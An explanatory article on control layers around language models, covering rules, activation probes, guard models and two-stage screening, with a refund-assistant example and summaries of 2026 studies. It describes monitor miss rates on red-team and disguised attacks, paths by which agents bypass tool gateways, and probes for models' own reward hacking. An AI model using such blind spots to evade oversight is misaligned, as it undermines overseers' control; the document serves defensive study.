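# Compact control layers around language models, compared with rules and schemas

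## What a control layer around a language model is

A control layer is a component, separate from a language model, that observes the model while it runs and can block, redirect or alter what it does. The model it surrounds is called the protected model. Companies use control layers to stop a chatbot from helping with a crime, keep personal data out of its replies, or hold back a payment that breaks company policy. Some control layers are a few lines of ordinary code. Others are classifiers trained on examples, ranging from a single list of weights to a second language model.

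Designers favour compact layers because of cost, since a layer usually runs on every request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind point out that adding a second model about as capable as the first can double the bill.

### From tokens to tool calls

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a series of processing stages. These stages are also called layers, but they are parts of the model, not control layers. Each stage updates the vector using information from earlier tokens. The vectors computed during this process are called activations. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, a vector typically holds between 3,000 and 8,000 numbers, according to *GAVEL* (2026), a paper on monitoring activations.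 The model uses the last vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model uses these scores to pick one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a database query, a web search or a payment system. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model either replies to the user or calls a tool at each step, and the tool's output is added to the text the model reads at the next step. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments as text in an agreed format. An ordinary program around the model, often called the harness, reads that text and carries out the call.

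For example, an online shop might have an assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model looks up the order, then writes a call to the refund tool with the order number and an amount, and the harness passes the call to the payment system. Everything before that last step is text, so a mistake costs the shop nothing until the payment system receives the call and moves the money.

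### What a layer observes, how it decides, what it can do

Three things define a control layer: what it observes, how it decides, and what it can do. It may observe the customer's message, the model's activations, a draft reply, a proposed tool call, or the record of earlier calls. It may decide using a rule, a schema, or a learned classifier. A rule is a handwritten condition that ordinary code checks, with the same verdict every time for the same input. A schema formally describes the fields and values that an output must have. A learned classifier computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The layer's possible actions are to allow, block, rewrite, escalate to a person or a more expensive check, or steer, which means changing the activations while the model runs.

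Control layers differ in the actions they can take. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the actions already carried out, the proposed action and any classifier scores, and returns a decision to allow the proposed action, block it or replace it with another. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can also return corrective feedback so that the agent tries again. Once the agent has used up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) is a software library for running probes (small classifiers trained on activations) on live traffic, where a probe can signal continue, flag or abort. The library can also run probes separately, logging their results without delaying the response. A probe run this way is a monitor, and it becomes part of a control layer only when something acts on its results.

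A designer also has to decide what happens when the check itself breaks. Khatri's library lets the operator set a time limit on a probe. If the probe overruns or crashes, the request either goes through (the layer fails open) or stops (it fails closed). Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitoring and failing closed where unchecked output is worse than a truncated reply.

Published taxonomies mostly classify control layers by one of these three parts. Hong and colleagues classify them by how the layer decides. Their neural guardrails use trained models as judges, and their symbolic guardrails use conventional software checks, such as access control and argument validation. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) sorts more by role and position, into monitoring tools, gateways between an agent and its tools, guardrails that screen content, and access control over single actions.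 The broadest scheme is probably the one in *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 32 studies and lists thirteen actions (such as block, filter, flag, modify and defer), a similar number of targets, and three underlying techniques: rules, learned models and hybrids. Some of the actions, such as sending the same request several times in parallel, are closer to reliability engineering than to control. The paper's literature search ended in March 2024, and its targets do not include activations.

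Practitioners' lists of guardrails tend to classify some by technique and others by purpose. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, for example, names seven types, including a relevance classifier, a filter for personal data, simple rules such as blocklists and length limits, and a risk rating for each tool. This mix is fine for a checklist but makes it hard to compare designs.

### The five places where it can sit

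A control layer can attach to a language model at five points.

| Position | What the layer receives | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message and other incoming text, before the model processes it | Refuse the request, or edit the text |
| Activations | The vectors that the model computes while it reads and writes | Stop the request partway, or alter the vectors |
| Token selection | The scores for every possible next token | Rule out some tokens |
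| Output | The reply, whole or in chunks | Withhold or rewrite it |
| Tool call | The tool's name and the arguments | Allow, block or replace the call, or ask a person |

An internal control layer works at the second position. Layers at the other positions handle text or the scores used to generate it. A layer that needs only text works with any model, including one that a company rents through a programming interface and cannot open up. An internal layer needs access to the model's computation and is tied to one version of the model, because another version may represent the same content differently. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) draws this contrast. However, an internal layer can act before any problematic text exists. How quickly it acts depends on the serving software. When Khatri's library runs on vLLM, a widely used engine that processes many requests at once,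 the model can be expected to generate at least one more token after a probe signals abort, because the engine schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests.

Token selection is easy to confuse with the activations position because both are inside the generation loop. Khatri notes that the standard extension point for token selection receives only the final scores, not the computation that produced them.

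For agents, the fifth position is especially important. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) treats the model as a policy that picks actions, so safety depends on whether the sequence of executed actions respects explicit constraints, not just on the wording of a reply. But a layer can check only the actions that pass through it. Toyoda and colleagues count 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. A gateway that inspects tool calls sent over the network misses calls to a tool server that the agent starts as a local process, as well as connections that the agent's own code opens directly. By their analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every design except monitoring in the operating system's kernel, and kernel records lack the content of the messages. Their reference workload exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of their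 analysis rests on reasoning about the designs rather than measurement.

If the shop assistant's only tools are an order lookup and a refund call, with no command line or open internet access, one checkpoint in front of the refund tool is enough to control how it sends money out. A general-purpose coding agent has no single point where one checkpoint could cover all its actions.

### How it differs from safety training and from the prompt

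Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and they write instructions into the prompt, such as "never refund more than the purchase price". Both methods depend on how the protected model behaves. A control layer is separate from the model, so an operator can test, tighten or remove the layer without retraining the model, and the layer's decisions do not depend on whether the model followed its instructions.

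According to Kramár and colleagues, a control layer is needed in practice because current training techniques do not make refusals robust enough against people who try to get around them. Hong and colleagues studied requirements that ordinary code could enforce and found that, when these appeared only in the prompt, agents violated them in 20% to 78% of tasks across three benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, which includes a simulated airline's customer service, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Newer models may well lower the rate further, but a company that cannot tolerate a single wrong transfer needs some assurance other than a low violation rate.

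Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its advice on agent security. It puts training and refusals in a model layer; content filters, guardrails and logging in a safety system layer; and permissions and escalation paths in the application. Control layers are found in the last two. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) also list online filtering separately from model tuning, and say that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model.

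The names are much less settled than the distinction. "Internal control layer" is a description rather than an established term, so a search for it will find little. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) calls "safeguards" and "guardrails" colloquial names for the whole mechanism. Papers on activations use "activation monitors" or "probes", and papers on agents use "runtime guardrails" or "gates". Papers also define "intrinsic" differently. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), an intrinsic guardrail reuses the protected model's own hidden states, in contrast to a standalone classifier. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) also counts safety training and classifiers on inputs and outputs as intrinsic, and keeps "external" for limits on what an agent can do. A separate classifier that reads only text is therefore intrinsic in the second paper but not in the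 first.

### How to count a layer's errors

A layer that decides by score can go wrong in two ways. Write *s* for the score of a case and *θ* for the threshold; the layer flags the case when *s* ≥ *θ*. Then

- the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases with *s* ≥ *θ*;
- the miss rate is the share of harmful cases with *s* < *θ*.

Raising the flagging threshold never raises the false-alarm rate and never lowers the miss rate. The operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, reports both rates because a miss can lead to harm and too many false alarms overwhelm reviewers.

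When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier flags can be harmless, even if its error rates are low. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 9 or 10 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 flagged requests is harmful.

The figure of ten in a million is only an assumption, but 0.1% is realistic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for some of Anthropic's classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public chat dataset. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. That is 500 flags per million requests instead of 3,800, and if harmful requests are about as rare as in the example, almost all of those flags are on harmless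 requests. The harm from a false positive depends on the action it triggers. A refusal turns away an honest customer, while escalation to a second classifier uses a little computing time.

Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUROC, which *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) defines as the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it can make them look better than they are. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares three ways of reading harmful intent from activations. Their average AUROCs were similar, at 0.982, 0.975 and 0.962, but with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 1%, they caught 80%, 71%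 and 61% of harmful prompts, so the weakest missed nearly twice as many as the best. Even a 1% rate is loose, since it would flag about 10,000 harmless requests in the million above.

### Five requirements for a shop assistant

The owner of the online shop wants five things from the refund assistant:

1. The refund call is well-formed, with an order number, an amount and a currency in the right fields.
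2. Refunds to one customer stay under $200 a day.
3. The customer has confirmed this exact refund.
4. No reply helps with fraud.
5. The assistant keeps its role through a long conversation.

Requirements like these are common in the literature. OpenAI's guide uses a request for a $1,000 refund to illustrate its guardrails, and lists large refunds among the actions that call for human oversight. Hong and colleagues use a rule that refunds above $50 need approval, and observe that either an attacker or an honest mistake can cause a violation.

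The five requirements differ in the information needed to check them. Checking whether a call is well-formed requires only the call itself. Checking the daily limit also requires the history of refunds, because two refunds of $120 are each acceptable but together exceed the limit. Ray uses a similar rule, which caps the total an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day, and relies on a trusted clock to supply the day. Checking confirmation requires comparing the call with something the customer wrote, perhaps many messages earlier and perhaps vaguely ("fine, do that"), and a customer who agreed to $40 has not agreed to $45.

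Fraud depends on meaning and purpose. An honest customer and a dishonest one can both use the same explanation of the returns policy, and no field in any record marks the difference. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) treats the functional boundaries of a customer-facing agent as a separate requirement and tests guardrails on out-of-domain conversations as well as hostile ones. In a long conversation, the assistant may also drift from its role in small steps. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, makes the general point that each step an agent takes can look harmless while the path as a whole is unacceptable.

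## Probes that read the model's internal activations

A control must be able to interpret language to check the shop owner's fourth requirement, that no reply helps with fraud. The protected model already interprets every message it receives. A probe reuses that work by classifying the model's activations, which adds only a little computation.

### How to build a probe

Suppose the shop runs an open model on its own machines and wants to flag messages that ask for help with refund fraud. Building the probe takes four steps:

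1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless. Some of the harmless ones should resemble the harmful ones, such as an honest customer asking how the shop checks claims of damage.
2. Run every prompt through the protected model and store the activations, for instance from one model layer near the middle. The model itself does not change.
3. Fit a classifier that maps activations to labels.
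4. Score a separate set of labelled prompts and pick the threshold that gives an acceptable operating point.

The third step needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is. Write *s* for the probe's score on a prompt and *ℓ* for the label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The sigmoid function squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and the penalty for that prompt is

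−*ℓ* log *p* − (1 − *ℓ*) log(1 − *p*).

The penalty is near zero when *p* is close to the correct label and grows without limit as *p* approaches the wrong one. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the average penalty over all the prompts.

The number *p* can be a poor estimate of probability. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, found that their probes consistently underestimated the stakes of a conversation relative to GPT-4o's labels. A control layer can still use such a probe, because it needs only a threshold that separates the two classes well enough.

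Probes can be trained on small datasets. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training prompts for their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,969 of them attacks. Harmful examples may be much scarcer than that. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) reports tests of probes for spam and dishonesty. When there were very few positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the classes balanced.

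A probe can be trained on labels produced by a model instead of people, and on conversations recorded with models other than the protected one. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the scores of a larger classifier. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label conversations, and they obtained activations by running other models' conversations through their own model. Both shortcuts save labour, but the probe can learn the labeller's mistakes.

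### From many token vectors to one score

A model computes one vector per token, but the control layer has to make one decision per prompt, so probe designs differ mainly in how they combine the tokens. In a prompt of *n* tokens, token *j* has the activation vector *x*ⱼ. The probe scores each token with the product *w*·*x*ⱼ, where *w* is a learned vector of the same length as *x*ⱼ. The product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

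The mean-pooled linear probe averages the token scores:

*s* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w*·*x*ⱼ

The moving-average probe, which Kramár and colleagues credit to earlier work at Anthropic, trains in the same way but runs differently. It keeps a running value *e*ⱼ that starts at zero, and takes the highest value reached:

*e*ⱼ = *α*(*w*·*x*ⱼ) + (1 − *α*)*e*ⱼ₋₁, and *s* = maxⱼ *e*ⱼ

With *α* = 0.5, as used for Gemini, the latest token contributes half of the running value, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

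An attention probe learns which tokens should count. In the Gemini version, a small neural network first turns each *x*ⱼ into a shorter vector *y*ⱼ. The probe then has several "heads", each with two learned vectors. The vector *q*ₕ sets how much weight a token gets and *v*ₕ sets what the token contributes:

*s* = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ·*y*ⱼ)(*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ·*y*ⱼ) ]

The probe needs to keep only the two running sums for each head, so the computation per token stays constant as the conversation grows, even though every new token changes all the relative weights.

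The hard-maximum probe, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, drops the weights and keeps the highest-scoring token for each head:

*s* = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ)

Their rolling-window attention probe lies between averaging and taking a maximum. It computes an attention-weighted average over each run of *K* consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. For one head,

*m*ₜ = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*v*·*y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ, with *a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ), and *s* = maxₜ *m*ₜ,

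where both sums run over the *K* tokens ending at token *t*. The default in the Gemini work is ten heads and *K* = 10.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. An ordinary token scores −1, a harmful one scores +5, and the probe flags a prompt if its combined score is 0 or more. The prompt contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens, and the rest is harmless. The attention probe has one head, which gives each harmful token 200 times the weight of an ordinary one. The last column covers a harmless prompt in which one token happens to score +5.

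| Way of combining | Harmful passage in 100 tokens | In 10,000 tokens | In 900,000 tokens | One stray token in 10,000 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 4.88 | 0.72 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Moving average, *α* = 0.5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Rolling mean over 10 tokens | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

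The mean divides the passage's contribution by the length of the whole prompt, so the same 20 tokens that trigger an alarm in a short message can fail to trigger one in a long message. Attention works for longer prompts than the mean does, but at 900,000 tokens even a 200-fold weight is too small. The maximum doesn't depend on prompt length.

However, a single stray high score can set the maximum, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain one. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of such a score, independently of the others, a 900,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm about 59% of the time. A rolling mean is safer because it averages the stray score with those of the other nine tokens in its window. The attention weights inside the window can remove some of that protection. If the stray token also got 200 times the normal weight, its window would score 4.74.

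### What a probe costs to run

Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for a linear probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They take the model to have 46 layers with 4,096 numbers per token in each. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, so it needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier built on a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, by the same rule of two operations per parameter. That is roughly 21,000 times as many as the multi-layer probe needs. A probe that reads a single layer would need 1/46 as many operations as the multi-layer probe.

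In the earlier Anthropic work, linear probes needed little compute and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. A classifier of that size is still far larger than a probe.

A probe can slow a model more than the probe's own arithmetic suggests, because the activations have to reach the probe and the reply may have to wait for the score. Alfano and colleagues measured this on a model running on four graphics processors, with each token held back from the user until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the four processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but output per processor was then about a fifth lower than without the probe.

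### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is a difficult subject because such requests closely resemble the questions defenders ask and look somewhat like ordinary programming. The probes read activations only from the user's input, at a single layer halfway through the network.

The training prompts were short, but real prompts to Gemini can run to about a million tokens, for instance when a programmer pastes in whole code repositories. Training on prompts that long takes a lot of compute, so the researchers wanted to know whether a probe trained on short prompts would also work on long ones.

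Every test set differed in some way from the data used for training and for setting thresholds. The harmless sets were

- ordinary coding requests from a different Google product than the training traffic;
- security questions that only look suspicious, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked;
- multi-turn conversations about security that never turn malicious;
- ordinary coding requests buried in repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

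The harmful sets were short attack requests, conversations that escalate over several turns, attack requests buried in long code, requests disguised using published methods, and requests that another language model had rewritten to evade the safeguards (automated red teaming).

To summarise nine error rates in one number, Kramár and colleagues used a weighted average:

*E* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

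Here *e*ᵢ is the error rate on set *i*. The weight *w*ᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on the security questions that look suspicious. The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise this number on a validation set of short prompts. They chose these weights because real attacks are rare and they wanted to almost never block an ordinary user.

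The main results for single probes, all in per cent, were these:

| Probe | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Red-team prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.13 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 1.73 | 14.15 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.88 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Attention, with a hard maximum at run time | 1.88 | 43.97 | 0.0 | 3.94 | 21.93 |
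| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 0.4 | 44.78 | 5.35 |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 35.50 | 2.38 |

The results match what the invented case predicts. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks, and the plain attention probe missed 87.88%. Taking a hard maximum at run time caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The rolling-window probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, and the researchers selected it for their further experiments.

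The selected probe has a weighted error of 2.64%, but it missed 42.46% of the red-team prompts and 26.25% of the escalating conversations. The weighted error is much lower than these miss rates because one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of misses on one of the attack sets. This weighting is defensible for a service with a very large number of honest users, but it makes the weighted error a poor guide to how many attacks get through.

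In an earlier version of the metric, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With thresholds set for that version, the same design had a weighted error of 0.88% but missed 69.61% of the red-team prompts, and it missed twice as many short attacks as it did with the later weight. They raised the weight to 5 because the miss rates were so high.

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem. The attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34% of the long attacks and had a slightly lower weighted error than the selected probe, but its training cost was 22 times as high. Activations take up far more space than text. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, a million-token prompt produces about 8 gigabytes from a single model layer, and the researchers could not fit their long training set into accelerator memory. For a developer who retrains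 probes often or wants to try thousands of designs, a better way of combining tokens is cheaper.

Google searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it generated about 2,500 architectures. The best of them also takes a maximum over tokens, together with a minimum, which is some independent support for using a maximum. Its weighted error was 2.53%, and it missed 27.61% of the red-team prompts, far fewer than the selected probe.

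The ranking at the top is uncertain. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. When they simulated repeating this procedure, the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve one only 51% of the time, although both reliably beat the linear probes. Some test sets also seem to have been small. Every rate reported for the harmless multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests there were about 61 of them. If so, the selected probe flagged seven conversations (11.48%) and the plain attention probe flagged two (3.28%).

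The linear probes may also be a little better than the table suggests. On a collection of public datasets, the team's linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier research, also a linear method, reached 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. If the same settings hurt the linear probes' performance in the cyber tests, better training would improve some of those figures, though averaging would still dilute a short passage in a long prompt.

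On the same public datasets, where the training and test prompts came from the same source, the plain attention probe did slightly better than the rolling-window and maximum variants. So the new designs mainly help with prompts much longer than those in the training data, and a business whose customers send only short prompts may not need them.

The study also found that sending the probe's uncertain cases to a language model lowered the error further. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini.

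### Other designs and deployments from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues built a linear probe for Anthropic that is simpler than Google's but reads more of the model, taking activations from all layers at once. They adapted its training to replies that users see as they are being written. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information about weapons, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and every version that read fewer layers did worse. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests, such as those a chemistry student might make, more often than separate classifiers did. Anthropic uses a probe of this kind as the first check on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

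Google's study did not test probes that read every layer, but it suggests that the two approaches could be combined. One obstacle is that the disk space needed to store activations grows with the number of layers. Stored activations make it quick to try new designs, but Cunningham's team avoids the storage problem by recomputing them during training.

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI published a probe design for long sessions with agents. For each token, the probe compresses a vector of 5,120 numbers from one model layer to 64 features, then uses them to update a running memory of 128 numbers. The probe's score depends on that memory, so it can reflect both the current token and much earlier ones. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable weights, compared with 501 billion parameters in the model it reads.

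Alfano and colleagues also used a new labeling method, in which a language model splits each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labels every chunk. According to their comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI label whole turns, and Google labels whole conversations. In a matched test, they trained the same probe design on chunk labels and on session labels, and measured AUROC over false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance. For picking out harmful requests within a session, the probe scored 0.900 with chunk labels and 0.641 with session labels. Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947.

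The memory seems to help in the same way. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe with memory caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a probe that scores each token on its own caught 83.3%. The gap was much smaller when counted by session, at 94.1% and 92.7%, so the simpler probe would do nearly as well in a layer that only has to decide whether to suspend an account. Locating the harm matters more in a layer that stops one action and lets the rest of the session continue. But even the probe with memory gave its first alert after the first harmful chunk in 795 of 2,828 harmful sessions.

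A 5% false-positive rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but the harmless sessions in this dataset were deliberately difficult. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 real coding sessions. A stricter setting reduced that to 0.09%, but it also reduced detection of harmful chunks in the main test from 93.1% to 65.0%. At the stricter setting, the probe detected 92.1% of harmful sessions generated by the company's own red-teaming system and 72.7% of those drawn from deployment data. The second figure is probably the better guide to real use. Both figures measure agreement with the labelling model, which seems to have missed some harm. When the researchers looked at chunks that the probe had flagged but the model had labelled harmless, many appeared to be harmful.

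This probe kept improving with more data and had not clearly plateaued at about a million labelled chunks. Cunningham's team found that their linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of their training set. The datasets differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a simple probe could plausibly run out of capacity sooner than one with a memory.

Developers now use probes to monitor the models' own behavior as well as to guard against misuse by users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes form the system's lowest level, "Layer 0", beneath a reviewing model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in ways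 its designers did not intend. These probes run in real time, so they could stop an agent partway through a task. They could also help review its record afterwards.

### What a probe needs

A probe needs the protected model's activations, so a company that rents its model can use one only if the provider runs it. A company that hosts its own model needs serving software that exposes the activations. In vLLM, one batch mixes tokens from many users, so Khatri's library has to match each row to its request and position before a probe can score it. Alfano and colleagues have built their probe into vLLM and SGLang, another widely used engine.

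Each probe is also trained for one model and one policy. To switch to a different model, the developer has to run the labelled prompts through the new model and fit the probe again. Even an update to the same model can change the error rates. If the shop wants its probe to also catch abuse of discount codes, it needs new labelled examples and has to retrain the probe.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the need for labels or to improve the probe's inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons, the individual units inside the model, as detectors without any training. These generally beat keyword search at finding harmful text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) studied two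 changes to the plain linear probe. One uses a prompt written for the monitoring task, which requires extra computation at run time. The other gives the probe the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token.

### What a probe cannot show

A probe learns a pattern in the activations that correlates with the label, which may not be the pattern the developer intended. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe to recognise high-stakes conversations, and it flagged the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit". Jokes about serious subjects lowered its score. Similarly, if most of a fraud probe's harmful training examples happened to mention a chargeback, the probe might flag any honest customer who used the word.

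An accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads, because probing measures correlation rather than causation (*The Dual-Stream Transformer*, 2026). A model's activations contain a lot of information about the text it has read, and some of it may not affect what the model does next. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the activations and see if the behaviour changes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports such a test for hallucinations, which are false statements by a model. Probes could detect hallucinations, but altering the activations did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output was also at least as good a signal as the probe. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could give a warning before the model wrote its first word.

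Correlation may be enough for a layer that only has to block fraud, but it is less likely to be enough when a developer hopes that a probe will reveal something the text does not, such as a concealed aim. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a monitor's success depends on access to the computation that produced the behaviour. The monitors had to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. One group of monitors trained on the original run. Others trained on versions in which the researchers had changed the model's computation by paraphrasing the text, packing the whole exchange into a single message, or adding a system prompt.

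The monitors kept most of their performance without the original run. For Qwen3-14B, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 with the original run, 0.95 with the exchange in a single message, and 0.88 with paraphrased text. Across all the models and both tasks, the original run improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. These monitors were adapters that could draw on the model's whole record of the conversation, so the result applies to small probes only by analogy. It suggests that a monitor relies mostly on what the activations retain of the text, and less on any trace of how the model reached its decision. The original run helped noticeably more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour, because in those cases the meaning of the text alone does not determine what the model will do.

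## Separate classifier models and two-stage screening

A company that cannot access its model's activations can instead use a guard model, a separate and usually small language model trained or prompted to classify text as allowed or not. Running a second model on all traffic is expensive, so developers have looked for ways to run it on only a small part, and a probe is a good way to choose that part.

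### What a guard model reads

A guard model can classify a user's prompt, the main model's reply, or both together against a safety policy (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026). The best-known early example is Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023 after fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model for moderation. Llama Guard takes a list of risk categories and the conversation as input and generates a verdict as text.

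Because the categories are part of the text that Llama Guard reads, an operator can change them without retraining the model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives the example of banning all mention of cryptocurrencies. Some guards are better prepared by their training for such changes than others. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests two recent guards on the moderation rules of Bluesky, a social network. Llama Guard 4 applies its own list of harms unless the operator replaces it, while Shieldstral 1.0 was trained to adapt when policies change. That flexibility took some extra computing, because the researchers ran Shieldstral ten times on each post, once for each kind of harm, with the full policy in every call. They treated a post as safe if all ten scores were below 0.5.

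| Open guard model | Parameters | Where the policy comes from |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7 billion | Built-in list of harms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Built-in list, which the operator can replace |
| NeMoGuard-ContentSafety | 8 billion | Configurable list of risks |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3 billion | The operator, at run time |
| AdaGuard | 4 billion | The operator, at run time |

WildGuard also detects whether the protected model refused the request, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). This is useful because a harmful request may need no further action if the model has already refused it.

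Some newer guards, such as GuardReasoner and Nemotron-Safety-Reasoning, write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *PolicyMem* (2026) compares both with other methods. Reasoning makes every check slower and more expensive. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard that decides for each policy whether to reason first. At almost every training step, reasoning corrected more verdicts than it made wrong.

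On a test with policies supplied at run time, AdaGuard scored 88.2, ahead of every other dedicated guard in the comparison, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. But Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model with no special training as a guard, scored 88.8. A company that already runs a capable general model may therefore gain little accuracy from a dedicated guard, though the guard is a much smaller model.

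### From a written policy to a classifier

Anthropic trains its guard models from a written policy that it calls a constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe it as a set of rules in ordinary language that define what is allowed and what is not. In their example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. They turn the rules into a classifier in five steps:

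1. A language model that has learned to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests for every category and then both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model filters out any refusals that slipped in by accident.
3. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known disguises.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known attack techniques writes new attacks.
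5. The researchers add ordinary harmless text and train a language model to predict the labels.

The allowed categories keep the classifier from blocking everything near a forbidden subject. The shop might forbid writing a false damage claim but allow explaining how staff check claims and helping a customer describe real damage. When the policy changes, the shop would edit the lists, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

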